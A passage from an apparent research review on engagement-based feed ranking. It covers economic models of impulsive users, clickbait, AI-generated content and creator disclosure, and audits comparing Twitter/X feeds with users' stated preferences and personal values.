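Industry experience seems to support this. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that companies widely abandoned systems that used people's ratings because those systems were worse at predicting behaviour. But that comparison can't settle the dispute, since it judges systems by how well they predict behaviour.

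A deeper objection is that Kleinberg and colleagues make a value judgement when they treat the reflective self's wishes as the user's real preferences. A person who means to read about pensions but watches comedy instead may have made a poor plan and benefited from relaxing. If an item watched on impulse gives enjoyment worth e, and that enjoyment counts, the user loses W − e instead of W. Once e reaches W, moreishness does no harm. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defends a different standard, the choices people would make with enough information, better options and sufficient self-control. Neither clicks nor quick surveys measure those choices directly.

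The simplest defence of engagement ranking would be that p is small. Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p for any platform, but they suggest ways to investigate it. One is to ask people after each session how satisfied they are. If p is greater than q, satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions get longer, and if q is greater, it must eventually rise. Another is to ask people how long they had meant to stay. Both methods depend on stated preferences, so aspirational answers could distort the results.

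Inserting breaks into the feed avoids that problem. A break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so it should matter most where impulse is strong. If p is 0.9, replacing one item in ten with a break that doesn't itself tempt people to continue lowers p to 0.81, and the impulsive part of the average session falls from 9 items to about 4.3. If p is 0.2, that part hardly changes. Some people will leave only because the break annoys them, so it would help to compare the effect of breaks across different kinds of content and to see whether more people switch breaks on as the platform raises engagement. Choices made in the laboratory offer a separate check on the two-self idea. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) combines a self that maximises utility with one that picks options at random in proportion to their appeal, and derives patterns of choice that standard models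 do not predict.

The threat of users leaving limits how badly a platform can treat them, as defenders also argue, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it only protects users from a net loss, because they stay unless their utility would fall below zero. The threat protects users more when some have better alternatives than others. Those with the best alternatives leave first, and a platform that counts active users as well as minutes will notice, much as Pinterest did when it tracked return visits. The argument also assumes that users correctly judge how a visit will affect them. If they underestimate their own impulses, they will keep coming back even though visits leave them worse off, and the model will make engagement ranking look better than it is. An experiment could test this by raising engagement for some users over several months and counting how many stopped visiting.

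In Germano and colleagues' model, readers cannot leave the platform. If moderates quit when extreme items filled the top of the feed, the platform would lose clicks by setting a high weight on shares, η, and might lower it without a tax. The model also holds the supply of items fixed, although creators would respond to η. But the harm would remain even if every share perfectly expressed what the sharer wanted, so the defence that engagement reveals preference doesn't rebut the model. A critic has to deny that extreme readers share more, or that people click on items because they are near the top. Platforms' own logs could settle both questions, topic by topic. Testing the whole feedback loop between sharing and ranking would mean changing η for entire communities, since changing one person's feed leaves everyone else's shares as they were.

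## Models of producers who compete for ranked attention

A ranking rule affects what people make as well as what they see. The models of impulsive readers and partisan sharers leave out the effect on what people make because they assume a fixed set of posts. In other models, creators compete in the feed by working out what the ranking will reward and then deciding what to make.

### Quality and tricks

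Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each creator put effort into two things. Quality makes an item better for the reader, and tricks, such as a sensational headline or an outraged tone, make it worse. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so more cheaply. In the simplest version, with q for quality and x for tricks:

engagement = q + x

reader's utility = q − x/t + α

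creator's cost = q + γx

Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is what the reader gets from an item made with no effort, and γ, which is below 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The reader's utility is the standard of user value. The platform considers only items that would give this reader a utility of at least zero, and shows the most engaging of them. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows the item, and pays the cost either way:

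payoff = chance that the platform shows the item − cost

If two rivals made identical items, either could win every reader by adding slightly more tricks, quality or both, so creators randomise. Suppose there are two creators, with t = 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. An item can contain up to 0.5 units of tricks before the reader would be better off without it. Beyond that, each extra unit of tricks needs a unit of quality to keep the reader, so an item with x units of tricks needs quality q = x − 0.5 and costs 1.1x − 0.5. In equilibrium, every level of tricks that creators use yields the same expected profit, which here is zero, so the chance of beating the rival equals the cost. That chance reaches 1 when x is about 1.36, which is the most that anyone uses. On average, creators spend as much as the attention they win is worth to them.

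Readers put up with tricks only in items good enough to make up for them, so quality and tricks rise together. When readers differ in tolerance, Immorlica and colleagues can guarantee this pattern only among items aimed at the same group. They looked for it in tweets that 1,730 people had rated in a survey, measuring tricks by how angry the author seemed and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the newest-first feed. This is poor evidence for the model because likes are a form of engagement, so angry tweets might get more of them without being any better.

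Immorlica and colleagues compare engagement ranking with two baselines, one that ranks by quality alone and one that picks at random among acceptable items. For the two creators in the example, their formulas give these averages for the item the reader sees:

| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Reader's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.62 | about 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
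| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that random selection is better for readers than engagement ranking whenever all readers have the same tolerance for tricks and α is positive. This is because creators who can't influence their chances of being selected don't bother with tricks. With two groups of readers, either method can be better.

Ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, but only if readers' tolerances vary widely. A creator then has to choose one group to please. With N groups, the creator can expect to win only about 1/N of the readers, and so invests little. If all readers are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking, so a platform that cares only about engagement has no reason to switch.

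Surprisingly, average quality in Immorlica and colleagues' model falls when tricks take more effort, because creators have to put more of their effort into tricks to stay competitive. In the example, average quality is 0.67 when tricks take no effort, 0.56 when γ is 0.1 and 0.28 when γ is 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking rules, which would make the rules easier to game. But in this example publishing the rules would not help readers, because the additional quality only compensates for additional tricks. The reader's utility is about 0.01 when γ is 0.5 and exactly zero when tricks take no effort.

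### Cheaper production

A generative model lowers the cost of both quality and tricks. If both costs halve in the example, the average quality of the item shown rises from 0.56 to 1.17, tricks rise from 1.06 to 1.67, and the reader's utility stays at about zero. If the system ranked items by quality, the same saving would raise the reader's utility from 1.17 to 1.83. Whether readers benefit from cheaper production therefore depends on the ranking.

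The model lets each creator make only one item, so it leaves out the effect of cheap production on volume. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform pays $0.001 a view. An item that costs $100 to make needs 100,000 views to break even, and one that costs $0.50 needs 500. For $100, a producer can publish 200 of the cheaper items and break even if one gets 100,000 views and the other 199 get none.

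The failed posts mostly hurt readers. If the ranker shows each of the 199 to 100 people before dropping it, those posts take up 19,900 views and earn the producer another $19.90.

Cheap generated items also make it harder for expensive items to recover their costs. Producers have a reason to keep adding generated items as long as the average one earns more than it costs. Because people have limited time, views per item fall as items are added, and producers stop adding them when the average generated item gets about 500 views, just enough to cover its cost. A $100 item then needs about 100,000 views to break even, which a well-known creator may get but a beginner probably won't.

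Real producers face obstacles that the example leaves out. Someone has to choose prompts and run the accounts, the platform may suspend those accounts or refuse to pay, and a rule like X's reduction for repeated posts by one author makes each additional item less valuable.

### When creators use AI and when they disclose it

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform where each creator publishes one item and chooses whether to make it with AI. An item made without AI costs c and has quality 1. An AI item costs δc, where δ is between 0 and 1, and has quality v, which can be below or above 1. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue.

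Viewers value an item labelled as AI at only a fraction f of its quality. This fraction varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, since an AI-made diagram may bother people less than an AI-made memoir. The platform requires disclosure and detects hidden AI use with probability β. If it catches a creator, viewers discount the item by a further factor k for the dishonesty, and the platform imposes a penalty p. The payoffs are:

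without AI = (1 − r) − c

AI, disclosed = (1 − r)·f·v − δc

AI, hidden = (1 − r)·[(1 − β)·v + β·(f·k·v − p)] − δc

Creators whose viewers strongly dislike AI (low f) don't use it, because they would lose most of their audience if detected. Those whose viewers hardly mind (high f) use AI and disclose it. Creators in between have a reason to hide their use of AI.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their results with r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. If AI also halves the cost and matches human quality, so that δ = 0.5 and v = 1, the payoffs divide creators as follows:

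| Rule | Work without AI | Use AI and hide it | Use AI and disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure required, no penalty | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Disclosure required, penalty of 0.11 or more | 64% | 0% | 36% |

A penalty of 0.11 is 11% of the value of a human-made item. If the platform relied on its detector and did not require disclosure, 40% of creators would work without AI. Compared with this policy, requiring disclosure with a large enough penalty raises the platform's revenue by about 5% and lowers creators' total profit by about 11%. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that a disclosure requirement lowers creators' total profit, even when the platform gains.

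The platform's best penalty for hiding AI use depends on the quality of AI items. When quality is low, the platform should set a penalty that deters all hiding. When quality is moderate, it should tolerate some hiding so as not to discourage valuable AI items, and when quality is high, it should impose no penalty. A disclosure requirement benefits the platform only when both the quality of AI items and the saving from using AI are moderate.

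These results depend on convenient assumptions. A creator whose human work the detector flags can appeal successfully at no cost, unlike the Substack writers who complained about being mistaken for AI. Engagement also rises only with quality, so the model cannot represent a low-quality AI item that attracts viewers.

### Coexistence or displacement

In the disclosure model, human creation disappears once AI is good enough. With the numbers above and no penalty, this happens when v passes about 1.6, because even a creator whose viewers place no value on labelled AI items does better by using AI and hoping to escape detection.

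Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, reach the opposite conclusion. They model a platform that must meet a fixed demand for content in each of several domains, such as sport and pop music. The platform buys human work, at a price per item that rises as it buys more, and uses that work to generate additional content with AI at almost no cost. From x units of human work in one domain, AI can generate μxᵞ units of content, where μ measures how useful the work is to the AI. The exponent γ is at most 1, so each additional unit of human work usually adds less AI content than the one before. Work in one domain can also help generate content in another.

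No domain loses all its human work in this model. In some domains, the platform buys more human work than it needs because the surplus helps it generate content elsewhere. But human production can still fall sharply. In a single domain with a demand of 110 units and an exponent of 0.5, people make all 110 units without AI. If μ is 1, they make 100 and AI generates the other 10. If μ is 10, they make about 44.

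The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about AI. Wu and colleagues assume that the quality of AI items stays the same no matter how few people still work without AI, whereas Ai and colleagues assume that AI output depends on a continuing supply of human work. The second assumption is more plausible for news than for relaxing background music, since a model can't generate an accurate report of today's match unless somebody watched it. Ai and colleagues also assume that the platform pays for human work directly, but creators on an open feed usually get nothing when their posts improve other people's AI tools.

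Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, study this free-riding problem. Each creator's effort also improves what competitors can make with AI, so creators can gain by leaving the effort to others. They show that two common ways of allocating attention, giving it all to the best item or dividing it in proportion to quality, can leave creators with no stable choice of effort. Their model doesn't allow creators to randomise, whereas Immorlica and colleagues' model does. They propose that the platform give each creator attention equal to a fixed share multiplied by the quality of that creator's item, so that a rival's improvement no longer takes attention away.

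This guarantees a stable outcome that every creator likes at least as well as any other stable outcome, but it doesn't guarantee that creators will reach it. Suppose each of two creators has a share of 0.5, full effort costs 0.3, and a full-effort item has quality 0.4 if the other creator does nothing and 0.8 if the other also makes a full effort. A creator who works alone earns 0.2, which is less than the effort costs, but if both work, each earns 0.4. The outcome is stable if both work or if neither does, so if neither is working, the platform would still have to persuade them to start.

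### The argument that markets erode human learning

Cao makes a broader argument about displacement. People develop judgement by working on problems for years, and institutions used to reward them for it because only someone with that experience could produce good work. AI output now resembles such work on the surface. Telling the two apart requires closer inspection, such as checking citations, and that is worth doing only if

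g·Δq ≥ c_v

where g is how reliably inspection distinguishes the two, Δq is the difference in value between them, and c_v is the cost of inspecting one item. If evaluators stop inspecting, everyone receives the average value of the pool:

reward = λ·q_H + (1 − λ)·q_L

Here λ is the share of work based on long learning, q_H is the value of that work, and q_L is the value of the rest. When the reward falls below what it costs to produce the better work, some of the people who produce it leave. The average value then falls further, and more of them leave. Economists call this adverse selection.

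Suppose careful work is worth 10 and costs 7 to produce, quick AI work is worth 4, and inspection costs 3. Inspection is worthwhile when g is 0.8 (a benefit of 4.8) but not when it is 0.4 (a benefit of 2.4). Without inspection, careful producers still cover their costs if 60% of the work is careful, because the average reward is 7.6. If the careful share is 40%, the average is 6.4 and they lose money. A large increase in quick AI work can lower the careful share to 40% before any careful producer leaves.

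Cao sorts fields into four stages according to how far checking has broken down. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others:

| Stage | Field | Evidence cited | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking continues | Medicine | Doctors review AI-drafted patient summaries | That rising costs will weaken this review |
| Penalties sustain checking | Law | Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations | That penalties are why lawyers check |
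| Volume overwhelms checking | Research, software security | Invented citations and poor reports reach reviewers in bulk | That careful people leave as a result |
| Rewards ignore the source | Content platforms | YouTube and Spotify policies on disclosed AI content | That human creators leave and learning declines |

The evidence for the third stage is the most concrete. A check of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference found invented citations in at least 50, all missed by the three to five reviewers of each paper. At cURL, a widely used open-source software project, only about 5% of reported security flaws were valid in 2025, and AI had written about 20% of the reports. These cases show only the first half of the argument, that checking fails under volume. Cao also cites a 16% relative fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but employers could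 cause that by automating junior tasks, even if checking hadn't failed. The evidence for the stages comes from different fields at one time, so it doesn't show that any field moves from one stage to the next.

Adverse selection assumes that good and bad work earn the same pooled reward, and this assumption is the argument's weak point when applied to feeds. A platform rewards each item for the views it gets, so a better item can earn more if viewers notice that it is better, whether or not anyone knows how its creator made it. Adverse selection therefore requires viewers to respond equally to good and bad work, at least until it is too late to affect the reward. That may be true of health advice, which people can't easily judge, but it is less likely for comedy.

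Cao accepts that replacing human work may be efficient where AI output is as good and people simply consume it, as with entertainment. Cao's argument concerns work that others build on, such as research. Cao argues that handweaving's survival as a luxury is a poor guide to whether careful work could survive the same way, because machine-made cloth never affected how looms were designed, whereas AI-made text becomes training data and source material for later work.

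### What the models assume about quality, audiences and platforms

Most of these models assume that somebody knows how good an item is. In the model of quality and tricks, readers can judge an item before they open it and the platform removes anything that would leave them worse off, so clickbait fools nobody. If readers could misjudge a headline, their utility could fall below zero. A real ranker also has to show a new item to some people before it can learn much about it, which makes it profitable to publish many failures. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that items that get early engagement are promoted further, which is also why people pay click farms to fake it. Luck in the first views therefore matters, and a producer with 200 items has 200 chances to be lucky.

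The models also tend to assume a fixed audience. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, readers can skip an item but can't stop visiting the service, even though engagement ranking gives them almost no benefit. In their example, any rival service that offered readers slightly more benefit could take all of them.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, model producers whose consumers can leave for AI summaries. Unreliable summaries have no effect. As the summaries improve, producers first have to lower their prices, and consumers start to leave only later. Those who leave are the least well matched to any producer, so producers devote less coverage to matters of general interest and more to what their remaining audience cares about. This shift grows as the summaries become more reliable, but it is weaker when more producers compete. The model has paid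 content and no ranking system, so it applies more directly to subscription newsletters than to TikTok. People do seem to be leaving, though. Liu and Zhu cite a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks to ordinary search results by 39.8%.

Several models keep the ranking rule fixed while creators adapt to it, but platforms also change their rules, as Facebook did when it reduced the weight of the angry emoji to zero. Wu and colleagues let the platform choose its penalty, and Ohayon and colleagues let it redesign how it allocates attention, though finding the best allocation is computationally hard even when the platform knows how much each creator's work helps the others. Immorlica and colleagues suggest a more practical response, asking a small number of users about quality and ranking partly by their answers. Their results indicate that a platform that cares only about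 engagement might want to do this if its users differ widely in how much clickbait they tolerate, but would lose engagement by switching if its users are much alike.

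## Surveys and audits that compare feeds with what users want

In the models of competing creators, somebody usually knows how good an item is for its reader. Researchers who study real feeds have to ask people, and can then check whether a platform shows users what they say they want. Much of this work concerns Twitter, now X, because it offers each user both a feed ranked by its algorithm and a newest-first feed of posts from the accounts they follow. Volunteers install a browser extension that copies their feeds, so the researchers don't need the company's help.

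### Turning value into a number

The most direct way to measure what users want is to ask them about a particular post, such as whether they want to see more like it. Researchers can then compare the answer with how the platform ranked that post. But a survey makes people think about posts they would normally scroll past, and some people give the answers they think they should. Ratings of single posts also don't show whether users want to see those posts together. A football fan might want to see each of ten reports on the same match, but not all ten in a row.

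Audits of X have measured users' personal values using a theory by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The theory lists 19 values that people recognise across cultures, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. A 57-item questionnaire measures how important each value is to a person relative to the rest, so the result doesn't depend on what was in the feed that day.

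But people don't always want posts about the things they value. Someone who cares about personal safety may not want to read about burglaries. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let 47 people choose which values their feeds would favour. These choices had an average correlation of 0.39 with the participants' questionnaire answers, so the questionnaire is only a rough guide to the feed a person would choose.

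Researchers can assess source quality without surveying readers by applying scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, to huge numbers of posts. These scores rate the publisher rather than the individual post, and they don't cover personal posts such as a friend's holiday photos. They also don't measure what the reader wants. For example, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that some people want to see the misinformation their relatives are reading so that they can talk to them about it.

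Researchers can also ask people to design a feed for somebody else. This gives participants less reason to try to look good, and it shows what they think a feed should do. But they don't have to read the feed they design, and they may choose posts for a stranger that are worthier than the ones they would enjoy themselves.

In a 2026 study, participants said in surveys and interviews that they wanted high-quality content, but they often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard rated poorly. They blamed the algorithm, which they said prioritised engagement while they prioritised quality. The researchers then had participants whose engagement didn't match their stated preferences act as designers and select posts for a fictional user according to stated values.

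The participants may be right to blame the algorithm, although that is also more comfortable than blaming themselves. The gap alone doesn't show whether they are right, because engagement depends on what the feed offers. Suppose a feed shows someone 80 low-quality posts and 20 high-quality ones, and they engage with 5% of the low-quality posts and 10% of the high-quality ones. That makes four low-quality posts and two high-quality ones, so two-thirds of their engagement goes to low-quality posts even though they are twice as likely to engage with a high-quality post when they see one. To find out whether the feed or the reader is responsible, researchers need to know what else the feed could have shown.

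### The algorithm's tweets compared with the newest ones

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each user. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who completed 1,730 surveys in total. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. On average, between two and three tweets appeared in both sets.

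Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author seemed, and how strongly they felt the same emotions after reading the tweet. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents, and how it affected their own view of each side. Finally, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like this one, which was the single measure of user value.

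The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the newest tweets. Differences are in standard deviations of users' average scores for the newest tweets. A dash means the result does not apply or is not in the paper's main text.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
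| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 | – |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first timeline. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the newest-first timeline.

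Users' overall preference for the algorithm's tweets is tiny. It would look even smaller compared with the variation between individual tweets, because each user's score is an average over about ten tweets, and averages vary less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their tweets. That extra time is therefore poor evidence that users much prefer the algorithm's selection, and for political tweets it suggests the opposite of what they prefer.

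Readers reported more of all four emotions after reading tweets the algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether people come back. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions about the tweets' content, in case readers had misjudged an author's mood, and the results were similar.

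These comparisons hold each reader's tastes constant, because the same person rated both sets of tweets, but they don't identify which part of Twitter's system caused the differences. The algorithm's timeline could include tweets from accounts the person didn't follow, which the newest-first timeline left out. Milli and colleagues also cite a report from that month that Musk had created a special system to show people his tweets first. The average hostility across all tweets could also have risen simply because the algorithm showed more political tweets, since the researchers counted every non-political tweet as containing no political hostility. The 46% and 38% figures avoid this problem because they cover only political tweets.

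The sample was younger than Twitter's American users as a whole, and 77% of participants leaned left. The newest-first timeline also doesn't show exactly what people would choose without an algorithm. Participants may have found some of the accounts they follow through the algorithm's recommendations, and the people who run those accounts may have learned to write the angry tweets that it rewards. If so, both timelines already reflect the algorithm's influence, and the gap between them understates it.

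### Ranking tweets by users' own answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They pooled each person's two sets of tweets, scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

This selection was happier than the algorithm's and less angry, sad and anxious. It also contained fewer partisan tweets and less political hostility. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while those attacking the other side remained about as common. The two selections also didn't differ significantly in how they affected readers' opinions of the two sides.

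Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed more of an echo chamber. Twitter's algorithm had shown users more from the other political side than the newest-first timeline did, at 16% of political tweets compared with 11%. By contrast, earlier research on Facebook found that, for race and religion, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate choice, and not only a reflex that people would correct if they thought about it more.

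Readers may have been rejecting insults rather than their opponents' views. The pool contained only about 18 different tweets per person, and Twitter had selected roughly half of them for engagement, so it may have included few polite tweets from the other side.

Users could choose from only three answers, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the selection contained much less hostility and did not show people more from their own side. It still matched users' answers exactly as well as before, because the tie-breaking affected only tweets with equal scores. A platform could use the same rule, but it would have to predict most of the answers, whereas the simulated feed used answers that people had already given about the tweets it ranked.

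### Personal values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares feeds with users' values instead of their opinions of individual posts. The researchers studied 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024. They used quotas to match the country's mix of ethnicity, gender and party, although Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* describes the participants as randomly selected. A quota sample can still differ from other X users in unmeasured ways, such as willingness to install a browser extension.

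The researchers measured each participant's 19 Schwartz values with a survey, then used a language model to estimate which values appeared in the participant's newest-first Following feed and ranked For You feed. The accounts people followed tended to reflect their values. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.302 between users' values and those in the Following feed, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

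The researchers measured amplification by comparing how strongly each of the 19 values appeared in the two feeds. This resembles a selection differential for each value, with the Following feed standing in for the inventory. The correlation between users' values and the algorithm's amplification was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. X therefore tended to give less additional space to the values a person held most strongly, though this tendency was very weak for Republicans. The algorithm mostly amplified posts about following rules, tradition and keeping society safe. It reduced the share of posts about caring for others, being dependable, concern for distant people and protecting nature.

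The language model estimated which values a post expressed, so a calm post praising tradition would count as misaligned for someone who ranks tradition last. Headlines such as Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* made the result sound more dramatic by referring to ragebait, which is posts that people write to provoke anger. The negative correlation describes the change from one feed to the other, and the starting feed matched users' values fairly well, so the correlation doesn't mean that the For You feed as a whole opposed what users valued.

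That starting point could also produce some of the negative correlation even if the feed doesn't favor posts that users disagree with. Suppose 10% of all posts on X express concern for nature, compared with 30% of posts from the accounts an environmentalist follows and 4% from those followed by someone with no interest in nature. If the For You feed takes half its posts from followed accounts and half at random from the whole platform, the environmentalist gets 20% and the other person gets 7%. The environmentalist's share has fallen and the other person's has risen, which produces a negative correlation between values and amplification, although the environmentalist's share is still twice the platform's average. Comparing only posts from followed accounts in both feeds would remove this effect.

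### Whether replies explain the mismatch

Epstein and colleagues propose that the mismatch comes from the way X treats replies. They recorded what participants did on X in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well. Among Democrats, these posts were slightly misaligned on average, which is consistent with people using replies to argue.

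Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. If the other 93.2% were all likes and the predictions were accurate on average, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the combined score. In an essay Stuff reprinted, the researchers call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun". In their view, X learns most from the posts people argue with and then shows them more such posts.

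In the study, likes and reposts tended to go to posts that matched people's values, so Stanford's account is wrong to say that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The explanation depends on X giving a rare kind of engagement much more weight than other interactions.

The data are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because people can reply only to posts they see. If X showed Democrats more misaligned posts for some other reason, more of their replies would go to misaligned posts too. One possible reason is Petrova's finding that posts popular across the whole platform tended to be closer to Republican values. A feed that favoured popular posts would then suit Democrats less, even if it ignored their replies. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the partisan gap might come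 from the supply of right-wing content or from differences in how people react, and he declined to guess which.

The researchers collected the feeds in the two months before the 2024 presidential election, when political arguments were probably unusually common. The published weights were about 18 months old by then, and X may have changed them. A direct test would randomly assign users to different reply weights, then compare the values in their feeds. Field experiments such as the one in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) have changed feeds over weeks, but switching the whole algorithm on or off can't isolate the effect of one weight.

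X didn't respond to 404 Media's questions, but on 18 August 2026 the site added a comment by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirming that the algorithm had favoured replies. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said X had since given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

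Bier's comment supports the researchers' explanation more strongly than their own correlations do, because X can change a weight and see the effect. But he gave no data and didn't explain how X measures ragebait. His description of the change is also hard to match to the code that X released on 13 August, in which the reply weight for people who follow each other is 20 instead of the usual 5. That is 15 points higher, but only four times as large.

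### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

Instead of inferring values from replies, a platform could ask users which values they want to see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a tool that does this with posts from X. GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the tool adds up the products:

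score = w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + … + w₁₉·v₁₉

Each v is how strongly the post expresses a value, and each w is the user's weight for that value. The formula is a weighted sum, like an engagement score, but it uses expressed values instead of predicted reactions. Suppose a user sets the weight for caring to 1 and the weight for achievement to −0.5. A post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for achievement gets a total of 4. A post that scores 2 for caring and 5 for achievement gets −0.5. If the user changes the achievement weight to +0.5, the second post rises to 4.5 and moves ahead of the first.

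The scale gives a post 0 on a value both when the post contradicts that value and when it has nothing to do with it. A recipe and an attack on conservationists would therefore both score 0 for protecting nature, and an environmentalist could not use the nature weight to rank the attack below the recipe.

In their first experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a single value. They showed each of 141 participants two unlabelled 20-post feeds side by side, both drawn from the same pool of about 270 posts from the participant's own For You feed. One feed showed the posts that most strongly expressed a value the participant had rated highly in the questionnaire, and the other kept X's order. The researchers asked which feed contained more content reflecting that value.

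Participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% they would get by guessing. About 37% were right in all four of their trials, which about 6% would achieve by chance. Participants recognised feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked by respect, which the researchers defined as avoiding upsetting or harming others.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one slider, and others could move up to two, three, four, five or all 19. Participants then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. They were right 63.4% of the time overall, 72.6% when they had changed one slider and 61.5% when they had changed more than one. Changing still more sliders didn't significantly lower their success rate further. A platform could therefore let people adjust many values,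 but users would often be unable to tell whether the controls had worked.

Neither experiment tested whether people preferred the new feeds. A user could recognise a feed full of posts about caring and still find it tedious, and nobody used the feeds long enough to show whether users would come back to them. The researchers treat recognition as a minimum requirement, because users have little control over a feed if they can't see any connection between their settings and the posts.

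For the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the researchers also compared the order of posts in the new feeds with X's order. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.06, which means the two rankings put a random pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The result is also compatible with the milder interpretation that X's order is unrelated to users' values rather than opposed to them. The comparison also covers only how X ordered the posts, because X had already chosen every post in the pool.

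They also found that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's feeds. This is compatible with the audit by Epstein and colleagues, which measured which values became more common when the algorithm made the selection, and found that it favoured rules, tradition and social security. Pleasure can be the most common value in a feed because people post a lot of jokes and entertainment, even if the algorithm shows no preference for them.

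### When readers disagree about a post

Both the audit and the value-ranked feeds depend on language models to identify the values in a post. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) studied how far people agree with each other on these labels. They trained Americans to recognise Schwartz's values and screened out those who did badly on practice posts. The remaining 1,079 people rated 30 posts each, covering 5,211 posts with a median of six raters per post.

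Everyone who rated the post "Not every disability is visible!" agreed that it expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some saw a strong reminder to be humble when judging other people, while others saw little of that. Both readings are reasonable, so giving the raters more training wouldn't necessarily end the disagreement.

For each post, the researchers ranked the 19 values by how strongly each rater saw them and measured how well the rankings matched:

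| Whose ratings an individual's ratings were compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

These figures understate how far people agree. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each see one faint value in a post but choose different values, they agree about the other 17, yet their correlation is slightly negative. If both see no values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers have to leave the post out. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the individual numbers. People agreed less with untrained GPT-4o than with a random stranger.

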